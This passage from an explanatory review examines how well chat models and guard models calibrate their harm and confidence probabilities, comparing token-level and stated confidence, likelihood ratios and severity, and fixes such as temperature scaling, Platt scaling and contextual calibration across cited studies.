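All four guards had fewer false alarms and a lower ECE than the average chat model. WildGuard and Aegis had the best ECE and AURC, but their developers trained them on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same name. Without the overlapping benchmarks, the four guards' average ECE was 0.13, still lower than the chat models' 0.205. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful texts, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

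The guards gave no stated confidence, so the comparison between the two kinds of probability covers only chat models, and it does not include the largest current models. Hu added three reference models. GPT-4.1-mini had a token-level ECE of 0.146, in the same range as the better open models. GPT-5.4-mini has no token-level result because its API does not return token probabilities. The third was a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on a reasoning model's outputs. Hu read this model's probabilities after its reasoning. It had a token-level ECE of 0.109 and flagged 16.5% of harmless texts, compared with 0.368 and 84.8% for the ordinary chat version.

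All the texts are in English, and each model judged them in a single turn. Some labels are open to dispute. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled 150 of the texts, their agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis.

### How the measurement changes the comparison

A token probability depends on all the text before it, including the instructions. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this affects the comparison with stated confidence. They gave factual questions from four datasets to each of five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote an answer and a probability in one reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated probability and the correct/incorrect label fixed, and calculated the answer's token probability after different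 prompts.

Suppose the answer is "Jupiter". It may get a high probability after the original prompt, which asked for a short guess. After the bare question, the model might be more likely to begin with "The largest planet is", so "Jupiter" would get a low probability as the first word even if the model would name it later. The average token score was 0.732 after the original prompt and 0.149 after the bare question.

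| Confidence score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token-level, after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token-level, after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but the score was mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. In individual combinations, switching between the bare question and the original prompt moved the ECE gap between stated and token-level confidence by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap after the bare question (0.304). The method with the better ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where sampling error was an unlikely explanation. The same number changed under AUROC.

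Most of this came from the instructions. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply shifted the ECE gap by 0.031, while adding an instruction to give only a short answer shifted it by 0.175. The other choices had these effects:

- A stricter rule for which answers count as correct shifted the gap by 0.181 after the bare question, but by only 0.005 after the original prompt.
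- Using only the first token's probability, instead of an average over the whole answer, shifted it by 0.05 to 0.06.
- Other formulas for calibration error shifted it by at most 0.027.

Harm verdicts are probably less sensitive to the prompt than free-text answers. When Kim and Kang had the models answer with an option's letter, the ECE gap shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the five models, and the better method under AUROC never changed. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose gap shifted by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets. Hu also used letters and read the token probability in the prompt that produced the verdict, as Kim and Kang recommend for a model that scores its own answers.

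Under those conditions, both studies find that token-level confidence ranks errors better on average, but they disagree about calibration. Stated confidence had the lower ECE on Hu's harm judgements but the higher average ECE on Kim and Kang's factual questions. The calibration advantage of stated confidence is therefore less likely to carry over to a new task than the ranking advantage of token-level confidence.

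### A possible cause inside the model

One explanation for the poor ranking is that the stated number depends too little on the answer it describes. Kim and Kang replaced the model's answer with one of their own and let the model write only the probability. On average, the model gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one. It gave both answers the same number in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher number in 22%. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models to base their confidence on the answer and report that calibration improved substantially.

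In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the cause in the models' activations, the thousands of numbers a model computes at each layer. They studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They had each model answer every question 50 times and counted the correct answers to measure its accuracy on that question. They then fitted two linear probes, which are weighted sums of the activations. One predicts this accuracy, and the other predicts the model's stated confidence.

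Both probes worked. In Qwen, the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of correct answers, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. But the two probes' weights defined almost unrelated directions in the space of activations. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if the directions coincided and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar interpret this to mean that the model holds information about how likely it is to be right but fails to use it when it writes a number.

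A cosine near 0 is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and these too were about as far apart as random sets. Stated confidence can still carry useful information even if the two directions are separate. In Hu's comparison, the stated confidence of the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had an AURC of 0.102, better than the 0.205 of a random ranking. The separation may explain why stated confidence is worse than it could be.

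The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When they asked the model only for a confidence rating, the cosine between these two differences reached +0.26. When they asked for a rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence resembled those typical of low accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may mislead. They took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the request to do both tasks seems to have been enough to change the relationship.

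Their correction changes the activations while the model writes its confidence:

1. They find a steering vector, the average difference between the activations when the model states a confidence above 75% and below 25% on the same question. Eleven versions of the prompt, from cautious to confident, supply the examples.
2. Adding more of this vector raises the stated confidence and subtracting it lowers it. They measure how much by trying 41 strengths on a validation set.
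3. For each new question, the accuracy probe predicts how likely the model is to be right, after a correction fitted on labelled questions.
4. They add as much of the vector as should make the stated confidence match that prediction. The model then states its confidence 50 times, and they take the average.

On MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. A vector made from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on the other three datasets, though only slightly for Qwen. This shows that the vector controls stated confidence, but Miao and Ungar measured the improvement in calibration only on MATH.

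Nobody has yet shown that the method works for harm judgements. It needs access to the model's activations and labelled texts to train the probe, and for harm the probe would learn to predict agreement with those labels, including any mistaken ones. The main comparison also omits the probe's own corrected prediction. A platform with access to the activations could use that prediction directly as its confidence score, and would need steering only if the model itself had to write the number.

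## How much a value near 0 or 1 tells the reader

A moderator who sees a harm probability of 0.99 may conclude that the verdict is almost certainly right, that the post is worse than one at 0.9, and that little doubt remains about whether it is harmful. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Verdicts at extreme values could be right more often than others even if the content is no worse. If a model gives 0.99 to nearly every post, the moderator learns almost nothing about a particular post from that value.

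### ChatGPT's probabilities in 2023

In *"HOT" ChatGPT*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, whether 3,481 Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments about political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. Five crowdworkers had judged each comment, and the majority judgement became its label. Harmful comments were more common than in a random sample because the compilers had used a classifier to find comments likely to be harmful.

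One prompt repeated the crowdworkers' question. Two others required a yes or no, and two required a probability between 0 and 1, with one prompt in each pair also requiring an explanation. When ChatGPT had to answer only yes or no, it agreed with the majority on 87% of comments for "hateful", 82% for "offensive" and 75% for "toxic". The study reports this as roughly 80% accuracy. But most of the comments were harmless, so always answering "no" would have agreed with the majority on 88%, 75% and 77%, and ChatGPT did clearly better than that only for "offensive".

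ChatGPT often hedged when asked the crowdworkers' question. Li and colleagues classed these replies as uncertain and excluded them from the accuracy figures, which removed 201 comments for "hateful", 850 for "offensive" and 149 for "toxic". Agreement on the rest was 76%, 77% and 63%, lower than when ChatGPT had to say yes or no to nearly every comment. One reason is that its clear answers leaned towards "yes". For example, it called 48% of the non-toxic comments toxic. A clear answer could still be wrong, but the comparison doesn't show that hedging was uninformative, because the prompts differed and nobody scored the hedged replies.

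ChatGPT also seldom gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and it tended to avoid 0.5. The study's figures imply that about one comment in ten received a value in that range for each concept. ChatGPT rarely gave exactly 1 either. When asked for an explanation, it gave 0 and 1 less often, but values between 0.3 and 0.7 remained uncommon.

Li and colleagues then checked whether the probability matched the number of crowdworkers who had said yes. They divided the scale into six ranges, from below 0.1 (no votes) to 0.9 and above (all five votes). The range matched the votes exactly for only 36% of comments on "hateful", 35% on "offensive" and 19% on "toxic". The two ends of the scale look like this, with the shares among all comments calculated from the vote counts:

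| Concept | No "yes" votes: comments scored below 0.1 | No "yes" votes: all comments | Five "yes" votes: comments scored 0.9 or above | Five "yes" votes: all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 94% | 64% | 14% | 2% |
| Offensive | 89% | 46% | 31% | 6% |
| Toxic | 92% | 45% | 16% | 5% |

A very low score was good evidence that no crowdworker had objected to the comment. A very high score made unanimous objection several times more likely than usual, but still far from certain. For "toxic", the figures imply that most crowdworkers rejected the label for at least a fifth of the comments scored 0.9 or above. Li and colleagues doubted that a comment scored 0.6 was more likely to be harmful than one scored 0.4.

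### When almost every answer is 95%

The model in that study is long out of date, but some newer models use even less of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave seven small models 524 questions from TriviaQA, with a short prompt to answer each question and then state their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli pre-registered the study, filing its hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

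On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers, although their accuracy was 59–76%. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.527 and 0.683. Cacioli also tried ten verbal confidence classes, from "no chance" to "almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, apparently because the prompt led them to rate their confidence without answering the question.

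These were factual questions, and the result may not hold for harm judgements. Hu's chat models included several of the same models or closely related ones, and their stated confidence in harm verdicts, given on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged at most 85%. Gemma-2-9B's stated confidence also helped to identify its mistakes in harm verdicts. Cacioli accordingly attributes the saturation to the combination of model, prompt and task.

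Larger models can have the same problem. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's stated confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, but it chose correctly only 49.7% of the time.

### An attempt to train better confidence

A model that states nearly the same confidence for every answer can still hold information about which answers are wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions. It was right 57.2% of the time, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.805 on the same questions.

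The training was meant to bring this information into the stated number:

1. The model answered each of 2,000 other questions ten times.
2. The number of correct answers set a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.
3. Fine-tuning taught the model to state that confidence after its most common answer.

The pre-registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. But this also removed nearly all the low targets, so the model could do well in training by always outputting 95%. Its AUROC fell to 0.509, a result that required stopping under the plan's rules.

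Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. This run was not planned, so the result is exploratory. The model now gave a confidence of 5% for 494 of the test questions and 95% for 498, and almost never gave any other value. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. The AUROC stayed at 0.501 for a control model trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled.

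Neither number was well calibrated, since each was about 17 or 18 points from the observed accuracy, but both separated right answers from wrong ones much better than before training. The training also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so some of the separation may come from changes in the answers. These results come from one training run of one model, and someone would need to repeat it before relying on them.

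### Whether 0.99 marks worse content than 0.9

A post given a probability of 0.99 is not necessarily more harmful than one given 0.9, even if judgements at 0.99 are correct more often. To test whether higher probabilities mark more harmful posts, researchers need texts that people have graded by severity. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) provides 988 model responses that experts sorted into levels of severity. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 response only discusses the subject, while a level 4 response gives usable instructions.

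The guard models' token-level probability of "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with the severity level. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard's own model, that probability averaged above 0.9 at every level. The averages for Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge did not rise steadily with severity. Yin and colleagues conclude that a moderation system needs to predict severity separately, and they trained their model to do so.

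A weak correlation between probability and severity matters when a platform changes its policy. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, collected 4,000 prompts and responses at five severity levels, from benign to extreme. A language model proposed the labels, and people checked and corrected them. The strict policy allows only benign content, and the loose policy also allows low and moderate severity. For each policy, they used separate validation items to choose a new threshold on the guard's "unsafe" probability. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. If its probability rose reliably with severity, a higher threshold should have suited the loose policy.

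Part of this drop may come from the smaller share of unsafe items rather than from severity. Half of the items count as unsafe under the strict policy and a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to fall as that share shrinks. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.84 under the strict policy and 0.76 under the loose one, even though it separates the two groups equally well. The rest of the drop is still consistent with the probability being a poor measure of severity. Ding and colleagues propose a model that writes a separate severity score from 0 to 100, and report that its performance drops less when the policy changes.

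*Beyond the Flag* (2026) compared self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation service with four ordered levels of suicide risk: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. The scores generally rose with risk, but no fixed threshold cleanly separated neighbouring levels. The scores were least helpful for distinguishing the two most severe levels, behaviour and attempt, whose distributions converged around 0.70.

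Models can also give a graded toxicity rating instead of a probability. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the rank correlation between such ratings and continuous human labels was 0.24 to 0.38 on a large collection of online comments, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 on a sentiment task. The models could evidently use a graded scale, but their toxicity rankings matched people's much less closely than their sentiment rankings did.

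The Measuring Hate Speech corpus would allow a finer test because it gives each comment a graded score. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about its 50,070 comments, on matters ranging from disrespect to genocide. A statistical model combines the answers into the score and corrects for lenient and severe annotators. In the sample used by *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), the scores run from −8.21 to 6.30, with counterspeech at the low end and genocidal speech at the high end. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares language models' probabilities with annotators' judgements of nearly 3,000 of these comments, but it uses their answers of "no", "unclear" or "yes" on whether a comment is hate speech rather than the graded score.

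None of these comparisons tests whether, among texts that a model scores above 0.9, the worse ones get higher scores. Average probabilities at each severity level come closest. Hu's published data could provide a small first test. ToxiGen's human ratings run from 1 to 5, and Hu counted 1 and 2 as harmless and 4 and 5 as harmful, leaving out 3. Anyone could compare the released probabilities for texts rated 4 with those for texts rated 5 without running a model again, though there are only about 100 such texts. Until someone does a larger test, a moderator has no good reason to treat a text scored 0.99 as worse than one scored 0.9.

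### The likelihood ratio of a flag

How far a score should change a reader's mind depends on how often the model gives it to harmful and to harmless texts. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(score, if the text is harmful) / P(score, if the text is harmless)

Multiplying the odds that a text is harmful by the score's likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the score. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If a model is calibrated on a set where half the texts are harmful, a harm probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9 and a probability of 0.99 has a ratio of 99, so the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is large at face value.

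The same formula works for a plain verdict. The ratio for a flag is the share of harmful texts the model flags divided by the share of harmless texts it flags. The ratios below are calculated from Hu's error rates and do not appear in the study. The last column assumes that half of all texts are harmful, as in the benchmark.

| Model | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for no flag | Chance of harm after a flag |
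|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 1.09 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 3.4 | 0.10 | 77% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 4.7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 75.1% | 5.7% | 13 | 0.26 | 93% |

Llama flags most harmless texts, so its flag raises the chance of harm only from 50% to 52%. Comparing its misses with Gemma's would not reveal this, because the two models catch almost the same share of harmful texts. Llama rarely leaves a text unflagged, but when it does, the odds of harm halve. A flag from gpt-4.1-mini is strong evidence of harm, but a text it doesn't flag may well be harmful too.

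These ratios apply to one prompt and one set of texts. When Hu swapped the answer letters, for example, the more common type of error changed for Gemma and OLMo on some benchmarks. The ratios also average over all flags, and a flag at 0.99 may have a higher ratio than one at 0.6. On a real platform, the chance that a flagged text is harmful also depends on how common harmful texts are.

### Why a common score says little

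A score that nearly every text receives must have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts are harmful and that a model gives 0.95 to 90 of the 100. The ratio is highest when all 50 harmful texts are among the 90. The 90 then also include 40 of the 50 harmless texts, so the ratio is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

More generally, let c be the share of all texts that receive the score and π the share that are harmful. If c is larger than π:

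highest possible likelihood ratio = (1 − π) / (c − π)

The ratio approaches 1 as c approaches 1. The formula doesn't include the score, so the ratio is the same whether the model wrote 0.95 or 0.9999.

The same argument applies to confidence in an answer. Before training, Gemma 3 4B was right 57.2% of the time, and its stated confidence was near the maximum for 97.7% of its answers. Even if every right answer had been among these, only 0.572 / 0.977 = 58.5% of the highly confident answers would have been right. Near-maximum confidence could therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is right by at most 1.3 percentage points.

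A constant score can still be accurate. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), a language model rated the toxicity of conversations that people had also rated. It gave every conversation a 5, meaning "not toxic at all". The human ratings averaged 4.70, so people largely agreed with the model, but the researchers could not calculate a correlation because the model's score never varied. The model's scores were about right for these harmless conversations, but they don't show whether it would have recognized a toxic one.

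### When extreme and rare values are useful

Extreme values can still be useful. A model that gives 0.01 to half of its texts and 0.99 to the other half can separate harmful texts from harmless ones very well. After its exploratory training, Gemma 3 4B almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, and Cacioli's figures imply that it gave 95% about 3.4 times as often for right answers as for wrong ones.

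Extreme values may also be correct. Gemma 3 4B answered each training question ten times and got 84.6% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. An accurate estimate of its chance of answering correctly would have been close to 0 or 1 for most of them. Many harm judgements are probably as clear-cut. Of the comments Li and colleagues used, 64% received no votes for "hateful", so a model that predicted people's votes well would have given most of those comments a very low value.

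Small differences between high values can also be informative. The token-level confidence of Hu's six chat models averaged 94%, so on average at most 30% of their verdicts can have had a confidence of 0.8 or less. Sending the less confident half of the verdicts to reviewers lowered the error rate on the rest for every model. That half must have included some verdicts with a confidence above 0.8, selected by their order among the high values. A platform that rounds its scores to one decimal place would lose much of that order.

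If nearly every verdict has the same high confidence, the exceptions may be the most useful part. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right. It states 95% for 92 of them and 60% for the other 8:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68 | 24 | 74% |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 25% |

The model gives 95% only 1.2 times as often when it is right as when it is wrong, but it gives 60% seven times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. So a moderator can learn little from a 95 but has good reason to check a 60. In Cacioli's study of seven models, stated confidence was only slightly useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and that usefulness came from rare lower values like these. Even if people corrected all eight verdicts at 60%, 26% of the other 92 would still be wrong, compared with 30% of all 100 before.

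Scores clustered near 0 and 1 also leave a platform little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a text and image guard that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1. When the guard could flag no more than 1% of harmless items, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Chegini and colleagues' reasoning models had a similar loss at the same limit.

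A platform can find out which of these cases it faces by labelling a sample of its own texts and measuring what share of the harmful texts and what share of the harmless ones get each score. The ratio of the two shares for a score of 0.99 shows how strongly that score indicates harm for that model and prompt. Rare scores need a large sample, because a ratio based on only five texts is very uncertain.

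## Correcting the probabilities

A platform that has labelled a sample of its own texts can also use the labels to correct a model's scores. The simplest corrections fit one or two parameters and leave the model unchanged.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single number, the temperature T, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If z_u and z_s are again the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", the corrected harm probability is:

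p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_u − z_s) / T))

A temperature (T) above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves it towards 0 or 1. A harm probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the logits. At T = 2.7 the difference shrinks to 1.7 and the probability falls to 0.85. At T = 9 the difference is 0.51 and the probability is 0.62.

For each chat model, Hu chose the temperature that gave the lowest log loss on a random half of the benchmark's roughly 1,400 texts, then measured ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits.

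| Chat model | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

The correction reduced ECE by a factor of between 2.8 (OLMo) and 6.0 (Mistral). Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.03 on 700 texts because of small-sample bias, so little measurable error remains for any model except Llama. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token-level confidence for all six models before the correction, but only for OLMo afterwards (0.040 against 0.048).

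Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5 or change the order of the scores, so the verdicts, the error rates and the AURC stay the same.

The low figures are for the seven benchmarks combined. OLMo was right about only half of the BeaverTails texts, so a temperature that suits the combined set probably still leaves it overconfident on BeaverTails.

Platforms should apply the correction to the logits rather than to rounded scores. At T = 9, a text needs an original harm probability above 0.999999997 to reach a corrected 0.9. If a log file keeps only two decimals, 0.99 becomes 0.62 and 1.00 stays at 1, so no corrected score can fall between 0.62 and 1.

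### A lean towards "unsafe"

No temperature can remove all of Llama's remaining calibration error, because confidence in a yes/no verdict cannot fall below 0.5. Hu's figures imply that the less confident half of its verdicts were right only 40% of the time. Most of its verdicts are "unsafe", so these errors were largely false alarms. Even if the correction lowered confidence in that whole half to exactly 0.5, Llama would still be overconfident by 0.1 there, which would add about 0.05 to the ECE.

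Platt scaling adds a second number, an intercept, which can move scores across 0.5:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b))

The slope a scales the logit as 1/T does, and temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. A negative intercept b lowers every harm probability.

Suppose a model gives 50 texts a harm probability of 0.9, and 35 of them are harmful. It gives another 50 texts a probability of 0.6, and 15 of them are harmful. The model flags all 100 texts, but half of them are harmless. Temperature scaling cannot lower the 0.6 below 0.5, although only 30% of those texts are harmful. Platt scaling with a = 0.95 and b = −1.23 turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.6 into 0.30, which match the observed shares of harmful texts.

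The correction also changes the verdict on the second group to "safe". Errors fall from 50 to 30, but 15 harmful texts that the model had flagged now pass. A platform that considers a miss much worse than a false alarm might not want this trade. It could keep the corrected probabilities and flag everything above 0.25, which would restore the original verdicts.

The intercept depends on the conditions under which it was fitted. Llama flagged far fewer harmless texts when Hu swapped the answer letters, so an intercept fitted with one order would probably be wrong for the other. The intercept also depends on the share of harmful texts in the labelled sample.

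### Correcting stated probabilities

Temperature scaling takes logits as input, but stated probabilities already resemble the output of a softmax. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, use the term "re-softmaxing" for applying softmax to them again. If a model states 0.9 for "unsafe" and 0.1 for "safe", treating these as logits gives a difference of 0.8, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.69 for "unsafe" even at T = 1, where scaling should change nothing. A stated 1 and 0 become 0.73 and 0.27.

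Their remedy, the invert softmax trick, recovers usable logits by taking the logarithm of each probability:

1. ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.1 = −2.303, a difference of 2.197.
2. At T = 2, the difference becomes 1.099.
3. Softmax turns this into 0.75 for "unsafe" and 0.25 for "safe".

At T = 1 the same steps return the original 0.9. The true logits are known only up to a constant added to both, but that constant cancels out in softmax. For a yes/no verdict, the method is the same as dividing the log-odds of the stated probability by T.

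Wang and colleagues tested both procedures on three classification tasks, none of them about harm. The task closest to judging harm was sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For this task, they fitted the temperature on 5,000 labelled reviews and tested it on about 25,000.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, invert softmax trick | ECE, direct scaling | T, trick | T, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
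| Claude 2 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 1.12 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 1.39 | 0.31 |

Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for every model on all three tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on the film reviews, so correcting it required a temperature below 1, which made its scores more extreme.

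Direct scaling nevertheless had a lower ECE than the trick for both Claude models, averaged over the three tasks, and a slightly higher one for Mixtral. Its log loss was lower for every model on every task. Wang and colleagues still reject it as incorrect because it requires a temperature well below 1 even when a model is overconfident. The temperature is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is overconfident. This objection matters less to a platform that only wants accurate probabilities, since direct scaling of a yes/no probability also keeps scores in order and can be tested on labelled texts.

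Answers stated with certainty probably explain much of the difference in log loss. At Claude 2's fitted temperatures, direct scaling lowers a stated 1.0 to 0.97, while the trick leaves it almost at 1. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, Wang and colleagues add a billionth to each probability before taking logarithms. A wrong answer stated with certainty then adds about 18 to the total log loss with the trick and 3.4 with direct scaling. Anyone using the trick on a model that often writes "100" should therefore test several values for this addition.

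A model may also state probabilities that don't add up to 1. Mixtral's added up to 1 for only about 75% of film reviews. The trick rescales the probabilities automatically, but asking for a single harm probability avoids the problem.

### Corrections that need no labels

A new platform may have no labelled texts. For that case, Liu and colleagues tried two methods on their nine guard models. Both methods estimate a model's general bias towards one label and remove it.

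Contextual calibration measures the bias with an input that has no content, such as a space. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that label gets for the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If h is the harm probability of the empty input:

p′ = (p / h) / (p / h + (1 − p) / (1 − h))

Llama-Guard2 gives an empty message a 0.989 probability of being safe, so h is 0.011. For a text with a harm probability of 0.05, dividing by the empty message's probabilities gives 0.05 / 0.011 = 4.55 for "unsafe" and 0.95 / 0.989 = 0.96 for "safe". Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected harm probability of 0.83. After the correction, every text that originally scored above 0.011 counts as unsafe.

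Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give each label 50% on an empty input. That may be reasonable for sorting film reviews, since an empty review is neither positive nor negative. But an empty message is safe, so a guard model that labels it safe needs no correction. In terms of Platt scaling, contextual calibration fixes the slope at 1 and sets the intercept from the model's answer to the empty input alone.

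Batch calibration replaces h with the average harm probability over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. This assumes that half of the texts are harmful. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model judges a stream in which one text in ten is harmful. Its average harm probability is 0.1, so batch calibration turns a correct 0.1 into 0.5 and a correct 0.3 into 0.79.

### Results for the guard models

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with temperature scaling. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used that temperature for all the other datasets. For batch calibration, they used the whole test set as the batch. The table gives the average ECE on the seven prompt datasets.

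| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

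Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labelled texts are available.

The two datasets that contain only harmful prompts account for much of its success. Contextual calibration raises the harm probabilities of every guard here except Aegis-Guard-Defensive, and on a purely harmful dataset higher is always better. WildGuard's ECE fell to almost nothing on those two datasets, but it rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and from 0.198 to 0.390 on ToxicChat. On the five datasets that also contain harmless prompts, the averages are:

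| Guard model | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.197 | 0.178 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.207 | 0.220 |
| Llama-Guard3 | 0.192 | 0.199 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.197 | 0.152 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.155 | 0.157 |
| WildGuard | 0.181 | 0.337 |

Only Llama-Guard and Aegis-Guard-Defensive still benefit from the correction. Aegis-Guard-Defensive gained the most and was the only guard that wrongly classified the empty message as unsafe. The second table is the better guide for real platforms because they receive many harmless prompts.

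Temperature scaling was more consistent on responses, where it lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guard models. The exception was MD-Judge, which already had the lowest ECE.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Llama-Guard2 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.236 |
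| Llama-Guard3 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 0.280 | 0.262 | 0.384 | 0.276 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.265 | 0.190 |
| MD-Judge | 0.114 | 0.145 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| WildGuard | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.186 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that contextual calibration fails here because an empty exchange is a poor measure of a guard's bias on long conversations. The size of the shift may also matter. Five guards gave an empty exchange a "safe" probability of 89% or more, and contextual calibration raised the ECE of all five by 0.06 to 0.22. The other four gave less extreme probabilities, and their ECE either fell or rose by at most 0.02.

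The effect of batch calibration depended on the mix of labels, as its assumption implies. It lowered the ECE of seven of the nine guards on SafeRLHF, where exactly half of the responses are harmful, and left the other two unchanged. On WildGuardMix, where only 17% of the responses are harmful, it raised the ECE of seven guards, including MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.229.

All six prompt guards remained poorly calibrated on disguised requests that attackers had written to get past safety training, with an ECE above 0.26 after each of the three corrections.

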